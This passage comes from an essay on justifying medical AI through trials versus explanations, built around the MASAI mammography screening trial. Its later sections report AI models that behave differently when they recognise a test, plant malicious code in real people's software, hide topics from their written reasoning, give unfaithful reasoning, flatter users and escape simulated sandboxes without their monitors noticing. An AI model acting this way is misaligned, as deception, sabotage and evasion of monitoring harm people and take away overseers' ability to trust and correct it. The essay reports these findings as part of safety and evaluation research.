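Suppose we want to know whether women do better if radiologists use an AI model to help read their mammograms. Each woman has two possible outcomes, $Y_1$ with the model and $Y_0$ without it, and nobody can ever observe both. If hospitals chose who got the model, the two groups of women might differ in other ways, such as age. A randomised trial avoids this by letting chance decide. As Grote explains, random assignment makes a woman's group independent of everything that affected her prospects beforehand, including factors that nobody has thought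 of. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=0]$$

Here $T$ is 1 for women assigned to the model and 0 for the others. The formula equates the average effect of using the model (left side), which nobody can measure directly, with the measurable difference between the two groups' average outcomes (right side). It holds regardless of how the model works.

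The groups in a real trial can still differ by luck. For rare events in two groups of equal size, luck alone typically makes the counts differ by about the square root of their sum. If doctors find 60 cancers in one group and 40 in the other, the difference is 20, twice the typical 10, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If they find 6 and 4, the difference is 2, less than the typical 3 or so, and luck could easily explain it. Screening trials need many women so that the counts are large enough to distinguish a real effect from luck.

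The result is an average. Even if women as a group do better with the model, some may do worse, for instance because it causes a false alarm.

A trial can benefit a woman who has no decision to make, because the health service decides how mammograms are read. If the trial leads it to adopt a better method, any cancer she has is more likely to be found early, even if she never hears of the trial. Telling her about the result would give her no more options than telling her about a heatmap. But the result at least concerns how women do when radiologists use the model, which is what she most needs to know.

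### The MASAI trial

The most thorough test so far of AI in breast screening is the MASAI trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden. Their invitations mentioned the trial, and 172 opted out. After each remaining woman's mammogram, software randomly assigned the images either to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The women did not know which group they were in.

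In the AI group, a commercial model called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 had two readers. The model failed to process 342 mammograms, which were read in the usual way. Hernström and colleagues still counted these women in the AI group, so the results include the effects of software failures, as they should if the aim is to predict what happens in a real clinic.

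Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* in January 2026, after at least two years of follow-up. The table combines these with the earlier results.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women included | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
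| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared after a clear screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using the model found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. They found 76 more cancers, about three times the typical variation of 24, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. That is roughly one extra cancer for every 700 women screened.

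The trial mainly compared rates of interval cancers, which are often aggressive and are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers and colleagues tested whether AI-supported reading was "non-inferior", meaning that its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher than usual. The observed rate was 12% lower, a difference of 11 cancers, which is less than the typical variation of 13. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the new method passed fairly narrowly, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the 12% as a reduction without giving this range.

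Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer found afterwards, or 65 more in total. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, so the usual reading probably missed many similar tumours. Some of these will be found at a later screening, when they may be harder to treat. Others may never cause harm, and treating them hurts women without helping them.

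Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. They found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the least likely to be dangerous. Both findings are reassuring, but the trial has not shown that fewer women die. The higher share of cancers found at screening doesn't show that either, because finding harmless tumours would also raise it.

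The benefit may have grown during the trial. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per thousand women with the model and 5.1 without it among the first 80,033 participants. Over the whole trial, they found 6.4 and 5.0. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the model and came to trust it as follow-up tests confirmed its warnings.

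### What the trial tested

MASAI tested the model together with sixteen radiologists and a set of rules. The radiologists saw each mammogram's risk score before reading the image. The researchers intended the scores to make them look harder at high-scoring images and raise fewer false alarms about low-scoring ones. The rules required them to call back every woman whose score was in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of these women. A clinic that followed the model automatically would have called back the other 61.1% as well, and its rate of false alarms would have been very different.

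The radiologists also received a kind of explanation. For scores of 8 and above, the model marked suspicious areas and scored each one. The radiologists first read the image without the marks, then switched them on. Nobody compared reading with and without the marks, so we can't tell how much the marks contributed, and MASAI provides no evidence that radiologists can do without explanations.

The use of AI in breast cancer screening is better evidence about patients, who received no explanation of their scores. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes that the women would not have noticed any difference, because the examination was the same as usual and the AI was used only afterwards. Any benefit to them did not depend on their understanding the model.

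Other ways of using AI have produced different results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two other studies. In one, a model replaced one of two radiologists, and the number of cancers found rose by 4%. In the other, a Korean study in which one radiologist read each mammogram, adding a model raised the number of cancers found by 13.8%. The review calculates an average for all three but advises against using it, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

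A hospital that uses the same software differently can't assume it will get the Swedish results. Gommers and colleagues say their findings do not support replacing radiologists, according to ecancer. The trial used one AI model and one make of mammography machine, in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists. Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening, and each has to decide how closely to copy the trial.

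### Explanations as a substitute for testing

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls London's side of the debate the "Validation View". On this view, clinicians are justified in using a black box if it has passed the tests of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and devices. On the rival "Explanation View", they are justified only if they also receive an explanation of why the model produced its output.

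Holm counts Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who wrote about the "false hope" of explainable AI in 2021, among the defenders of the Validation View. They think explanations can help developers build better models but can't justify relying on a particular output. For example, a heatmap of a lung scan shows which area mattered but not which feature of that area. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the model relied on whatever she would have noticed herself. The three recommend testing models on as many different populations as possible and checking that patients do better.

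Holm replies that an explanation can be imperfect and still be useful. The ideal gas law leaves out a great deal about real gases, yet it helps people understand how gases behave. This is a fair defence in principle. But scientists have checked the gas law against real gases and know roughly when it fails, and Holm accepts that explanations of AI models have yet to meet that standard.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues make a similar case in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They distinguish a model simple enough to understand from a black box explained by a second model. The second model only approximates the first, so it leaves doctors with what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the black box works. Its explanations can also be unstable. Changing a few pixels of an image may change the explanation completely, even though the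 patient is the same.

Supporters of this view point out that doctors already trust many drugs without knowing how the trials went. It is usually enough for them that regulators have approved a drug and other experts use it. Patients trust their doctors in much the same way. This kind of trust is reasonable only if someone has done the testing. But Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most AI medical devices had reached the American market because they were similar to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial.

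American law also gives some weight to whether doctors can check a program's advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it. Programs that analyse medical images can't qualify, so the model that scored the woman's mammogram is regulated as a device no matter how good its explanations are.

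Babic and colleagues make one exception that matters to people who can't act. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses a model to decide who gets one, they think the model should be simple enough for everyone to understand, even if that makes it less accurate. They accept the lost accuracy for the sake of a fair procedure. This reason for openness applies even if a patient who is refused dialysis can do nothing with an explanation. The extra MRI scans in the other Swedish trial were also scarce, which suggests that a clinic should at least disclose its cut-off and explain why it chose it.

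Grote describes a proposal by Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) to trust a model on four grounds, all of which a hospital could examine before anyone had completed a trial: technical checks and validation, tests of whether the model copes with small changes, its record of success and failure in use, and the knowledge of experts. But Grote finds the proposal too vague to apply, because Durán and Jongsma don't specify how well a model must do on each. They define a reliable model as one that is more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a terrible model might count as reliable.

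### Whether accuracy becomes health

Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate model helps patients only if doctors respond to it well. People often reject a computer's advice even when following it would produce better results. This is most common among experts, people who have seen the computer make a mistake, and people who can't see how it works.

Suppose doctors working alone are right for 80% of patients. An opaque model is right for 92%, but doctors follow it for only a quarter of patients, chosen more or less at random, so they are right for 0.25 × 92 + 0.75 × 80 = 83% of patients. An understandable model is right for only 88%, but doctors follow it for three quarters of patients, so they are right for 0.75 × 88 + 0.25 × 80 = 86%. In this invented example, patients would do better with the less accurate model.

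This objection is strong against choosing a model by its accuracy in the laboratory, but much weaker against a trial like MASAI, because the radiologists' reactions were part of what the trial measured. If they had ignored the model, they would not have found more cancers. Grote points out that London also wanted trials to measure patients' health, so the two sides agree about more than Hatherley and colleagues suggest. Hatherley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was little evidence that even the most accurate models benefited patients, and MASAI has since provided some.

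We also can't assume that explanations would make doctors respond better. In the experiments with reviews and law school questions, explanations often made people follow advice whether it was right or wrong. To find out, we would need a trial in which some doctors use an opaque model and others use one they can understand.

Hatherley and colleagues also question whether hospitals have to give up accuracy. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models can often match complex ones, especially on data such as medical records, where each item has a clear meaning. The question is more open for images. Rudin and a co-author point to image models with understandable parts that lose little accuracy, while Babic and colleagues think a strict requirement for understandable models could make image models worse.

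### Shared decisions and respectful care

Holm accepts that clinicians can sometimes be justified in relying on a validated model without an explanation, but objects that this isn't enough when doctor and patient decide together. Holm borrows an example in which a model recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed and lists the likely side effects. Her doctor knows that the model is usually right but can't tell her why it recommends this operation over the alternatives. She might reasonably withhold consent until someone can explain the choice.

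A defender of validation could reply that the patient needs evidence about how long women live after each operation, how often the cancer returns, and what the side effects are like. A trial comparing the operations could provide this evidence, but an explanation of the model might not. Holm rightly adds that no model can settle the choice alone, because the choice also depends on what the patient values, but the same is true of a drug trial. In any case, the example is about a woman with an important decision to make, so it does little to challenge the Validation View for women who have no such decision.

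Another objection is that a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis may give less respectful care, even if the diagnosis is right and the patient has no decision to make. Patients want someone to answer their questions, and they can feel dismissed if they are told only that a computer made the diagnosis. An explanation may also help a patient accept bad news she would otherwise deny, or continue a treatment with unpleasant side effects.

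On this view, lithium is a poor comparison because a doctor who prescribes it knows why she chose it for this patient, even though she doesn't know how it works. She knows the diagnosis, and can look up who took part in the trials and how many improved. A doctor who passes on a black box's recommendation may know none of this.

The objection is convincing when nobody has tested a model's recommendation for patients like the one being treated, but less so when a trial has tested a rule for acting on the model's output. The screened woman's doctor can tell her that her score was above the cut-off and that the Swedish MRI trial found many cancers in women with similar scores. This is as good an answer as the doctor could give about lithium. If the MRI reveals a tumour, the doctor can show it to her and explain the diagnosis without mentioning the model.

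People who find black boxes disrespectful could accept some uses of them, such as a doctor getting a second opinion from a model when she can confirm its suggestion herself, as a writer checks what a spellchecker has underlined. The radiologists in MASAI came close to this, since they looked at every image and made the final decision. But they couldn't confirm that a low score was right, and a low score meant that only one of them would look at the image.

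Grote is one of London's critics but doesn't think patients should have to interpret explanations of a model's output, because charts and statistical summaries burden them too much. Grote would rather patients learn how the model works in general from a consent form or a doctor.

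## What testing leaves unanswered and explanation might supply

A trial shows how one version of a tool performed for the patients and clinics that took part. Doctors apply the results of drug trials to other patients because a tablet is the same everywhere and human bodies are broadly alike. Grote argues that the results of AI trials are harder to extend, since a model can fail when used at another hospital in the same city. Drug trials have the same problem to a lesser degree, and philosophers of science dispute how far their results apply elsewhere. But developers keep changing their models, and some models, unlike drugs, can detect that they are being tested. An explanation might sometimes fill the gap that a trial leaves, usually without having to reach the patient.

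### New clinics and new patients

Grote's main example is a model that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a kind of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. During development it outperformed expert ophthalmologists. When Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) studied it in Thailand, it couldn't grade many of the photographs because of poor lighting.

A week of trial use would have revealed this. An explanation could have helped too, but only a very simple one. If the software had reported that a photograph was too dark, the nurse could have taken another, and the patient would have benefited without knowing why.

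Staff may not notice when a disease is rarer at their clinic than it was in the trial, because the model works just as before. Suppose it flags 80% of people who have the disease and 5% of people who don't. At a clinic where 500 of 10,000 patients are ill, it flags 400 of them and 475 healthy people, so 46% of those it flags are ill. At a clinic where only 50 of 10,000 are ill, it flags 40 of them and about 498 healthy people, so only 7% of those it flags are ill. Counting what happened to local patients can reveal this drop, which a heatmap of one patient's image can't show. The chance that a flagged person is ill is also what a worried patient would most want to know.

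Developers can prevent some of these failures by training on more varied data, without understanding the model any better. Grote doubts that this will be enough in medicine, where datasets are small and privacy rules make them hard to share.

### Shortcuts

A model takes a shortcut when it bases its diagnosis on something that merely accompanies the disease in its data. Grote cites work by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021) on models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The models were very accurate, but many relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders.

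Signs of which hospital took the X-ray can have the same effect. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks trained on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from the other, and a network could identify which system an image came from with almost perfect accuracy.

A simpler example shows how much this could inflate a test result. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, of which 300 show pneumonia at the first and 10 at the second. A model that recognises only the hospital, and scores every image from the first higher, has an AUC of 0.78 across all 2,000 images. Within either hospital its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

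Testing on more images from the same two hospitals would not expose the shortcut, just as more records from the original hospitals would not have exposed the asthma pattern. Images from a third hospital probably would, but Orgad and colleagues point out that standard tests detect failures without identifying their causes. A heatmap that is brightest over a printed letter identifies the cause.

Grote agrees that heatmaps are good at exposing such glaring cases. They are less useful for understanding a whole model, because each one covers a single image and the highlighted areas are coarse. Developers can't remove every possible shortcut from the data because there are too many. They also may not recognise a shortcut, because medical knowledge is incomplete and a strange pattern may be an accident of the data or something real that doctors have missed.

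Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (2019), who developed a model that predicts acute kidney injury, tested whether it could also predict known markers of the condition. They also set the weights of individual variables to zero to see how its predictions changed. Grote considers these checks useful but no guarantee that the model will keep working.

A developer who looked through a few hundred heatmaps would notice a bright patch over a printed letter before any patient depended on the model, though a patient might well notice it too.

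### Updates after a trial

A software company may change its product overnight, while a drug company has to go back to the regulator before changing a tablet's formula. Zittrain's *Intellectual Debt* recounts how the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine patch to its payment software in 2012, and millions of customers couldn't withdraw money or make payments. One man spent a weekend in jail because he couldn't pay his bail.

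AI models can also get worse in ways that tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

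The MASAI trial took nearly five years to produce its final results, so a clinic that buys the same product today will probably get a newer version. Even a better model can do harm if the clinic keeps its old cut-off. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have a cancer that radiologists missed. The old version puts 690 women above the cut-off, including 30 of the 60. The new version ranks women more accurately but gives lower scores overall, so it puts only 400 above the cut-off, including 25 of the 60. The clinic would miss five more cancers until it reset the cut-off.

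The clinic can catch this mistake cheaply by testing the new version on stored mammograms from women whose later health it knows. This test won't show how radiologists react to the new scores, but a full trial of every version would take years. American regulators now let manufacturers specify in advance which changes they plan to make and how they will test them.

An explanation could reduce the retesting. If developers knew that an update had changed only how the model handles images from one make of scanner, they could retest only those images. Orgad and colleagues hope for targeted repairs that leave the rest of a model unchanged, but say these are not yet fully practical. The screened woman needs much less. The version number in her file would let a doctor or lawyer find out later which model had scored her.

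### Models with no single outcome

The MASAI researchers could judge the AI they tested by counting cancers. But no single outcome shows whether a general-purpose language model works, because it may write a letter, correct code and advise a patient within the same hour.

Good results on one measure may also be weak evidence of good results on another. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify possible causes and decide where to seek help. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever method they normally would. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be easier to use, but testing a model alone would still not show whether they are.

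Testing can also miss rare failures. If a model passes all $n$ independent tests, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is roughly $3/n$. After 3,000 passed tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day for a service that handles a million requests a day. This limit also assumes that the tests resemble real requests.

People can also search for inputs that make a model fail, even if it is highly accurate on ordinary images. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat in a way that people could not see, and a Google image classifier labeled it guacamole with certainty. Zittrain notes that similar tricks work on models that classify skin lesions, and that someone might use them to claim insurance money.

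Orgad and colleagues doubt that testing alone can rule out a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, because testers would have to guess the trigger. If researchers understood the mechanism, they might be able to rule out a whole class of failures at once. Existing tools are far from making this possible, as the small gain in the earlier SAE audit suggests.

Someone who asks a language model about her symptoms has a decision to make, and would benefit from a medical reference she can check. A person whose landlord used the same model to summarise her rental application can't check anything unless she sees the summary.

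### Tools that interact

In 2019 Zittrain introduced the term "intellectual debt" for what people accumulate when they use answers without knowing why those answers are right. The leaflet for modafinil, which keeps people awake, says the drug's mechanism is unknown. Zittrain thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug for that reason. But the debts add up when many unexplained tools affect one another.

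Testing every combination of tools soon becomes impossible as the number of tools grows. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of three or more. Even with drugs, doctors often discover bad interactions only after patients have started taking the combination.

Zittrain's best example involves no AI at all. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two sellers on Amazon offering a used textbook about flies for $1.7 million and $2.1 million. One seller kept setting its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the second set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. In each round, both prices therefore grew by a factor of

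$$0.9983 \times 1.27059 \approx 1.27$$

At that rate a $50 book passes $1.7 million after about 44 rounds. Neither rule was foolish by itself. The first seller wanted to be the cheapest, and Eisen guessed that the second seller had no copy and planned to buy one from the first if a customer ordered the book.

An explanation of both rules would have let anyone predict the spiral without a test, by multiplying two numbers. A simple price limit would also have stopped it, even if nobody understood the rules. The same choice between explanations and limits exists in financial markets. In 2010 automated trading helped to briefly wipe more than $1 trillion from American share indices during a 36-minute crash, and exchanges responded with rules that pause trading when prices move too fast.

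Few machine-learning models follow rules as simple as the booksellers'. Zittrain proposes keeping a public record of where people rely on unexplained models and depositing important data and algorithms where academics can study them. Researchers could then look for the most dangerous gaps in understanding.

Some information may need to reach the affected person. Suppose a landlord's ranking model uses a risk score from another company, and that company based a tenant's score on someone else's eviction record, which it got from a third company. To correct the error, the tenant has to know which company holds the record, but not how any of the models works.

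### Models that recognise a test

Patients' expectations can distort a drug trial, so researchers try to hide who is getting the drug. A language model may be able to work out from its instructions that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discusses the problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

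This matters only if the suspicion changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice told it in the prompt that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same statement made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

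*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a difference in the opposite direction at OpenAI. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it the correct purpose of the test made it do much better, and telling it a wrong purpose made it do much worse. So a test can make a model look either less safe or safer than it is.

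A model may also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026 an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the AISI test it was taking. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model believes the situation isn't real.

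Running more tests of the same kind won't help if the model recognises all of them as tests. Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is more promising, but real use reveals a dangerous fault only after somebody is exposed to it.

Explanations could add something here that testing can't. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that it was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge linked those signs to a specific choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic did not estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 measured both.

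Only the developer or an outside tester with access to the model's internals can do this work. A patient or tenant would gain nothing from seeing the readouts but has a strong interest in someone checking them.

### Reasoning that no longer appears in the text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies use this text to monitor them. This explanation is useful to people who can act on it, because an operator who reads a dangerous plan can stop the model before it carries out the plan.

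AISI's report found that models depend less and less on writing their reasoning down. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model could only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

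AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, restricted environments meant to contain them, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45) ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

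In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected. Monitoring still works when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. For shorter tasks, operators may need explanations drawn from the model's internal activity, if researchers can make them reliable enough.

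### Mechanisms as evidence about new patients

Philosophers of medicine have long argued about how much it helps to know why a treatment works. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that, to establish that one thing causes another, medical researchers normally have to show both that the two go together and that some mechanism connects them. On this view, a trial alone would rarely be enough to establish causation.

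This thesis is about establishing causes, but a mechanism can also help predict who will benefit from a treatment. The anti-clotting drug clopidogrel works only after the body converts it into an active form, mostly with the help of one liver enzyme. Some people inherit a version of the enzyme that barely works. The mechanism implies that the usual dose will protect them less, and the average result of a trial would not have identified them. Studies of patients supported this prediction, and in 2010 American regulators added a warning to the label.

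Jeremy Howick is more sceptical. One of his examples is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. People who have these heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In a trial of two of them, 63 of the 755 patients who took a drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson argued in 2013 that mechanisms are often a poor guide to new patients too. Knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, laboratory findings may not hold outside the laboratory, and mechanisms sometimes behave paradoxically. Applying a mechanism to new patients also risks circularity, because it assumes that the mechanism works the same way in them. Grote explains that evidence-based medicine similarly ranks trials above mechanisms, but allows evidence from mechanisms when there are no clinical studies.

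The first of these problems should be easier to solve for a neural network than for a human body. Researchers can inspect every number in the network and rerun it as often as they like, and its weights are the same in every hospital. But its performance also depends on things outside it. With a complete account of the retinopathy model, researchers might have predicted that it would fail on dark photographs, but somebody would still have had to know that the clinics in Thailand were badly lit.

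Zittrain adds that a theory gives people early warning, because they notice when its predictions start to fail. If radiologists expect a model to respond to calcifications and it starts giving high scores to images without any, they have a reason to investigate before the cancers it missed are discovered. A clinic with only a trial result might wait years for the same warning.

### Tests of the explanations themselves

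These benefits depend on the explanation being true, and many explanation methods do badly when researchers test them. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from a trained network with heatmaps from a network with random weights. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which left it nothing real to learn. With several popular methods, the heatmaps often looked much the same, so they can't be a good description of what a trained network has learned.

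Nishanth Arun and colleagues found similar problems with medical images in 2021. Grote notes that counterfactual explanations and attributions based on Shapley values also have reliability problems.

SAEs have a similar problem. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained them on language models with random weights, and the features scored about as well on a standard automated test of interpretability as features from trained models. So being able to give a feature a sensible label is weak evidence that the model has learned the concept.

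Written reasoning can be unfaithful too. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints in questions and examined cases where a model had used the hint to choose its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The problem persists in newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked targets in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. peralice found that Fable 5.2 had described its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code.

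An unreliable explanation method can still be useful to someone who treats its output as a lead to test. If a heatmap suggests that a model relies on a printed letter, a developer can erase the letter from a thousand X-rays and see whether the diagnoses change. If they do, the model was relying on the letter. A patient who receives the same heatmap has one image and no access to the model, so she can only decide whether to believe it.
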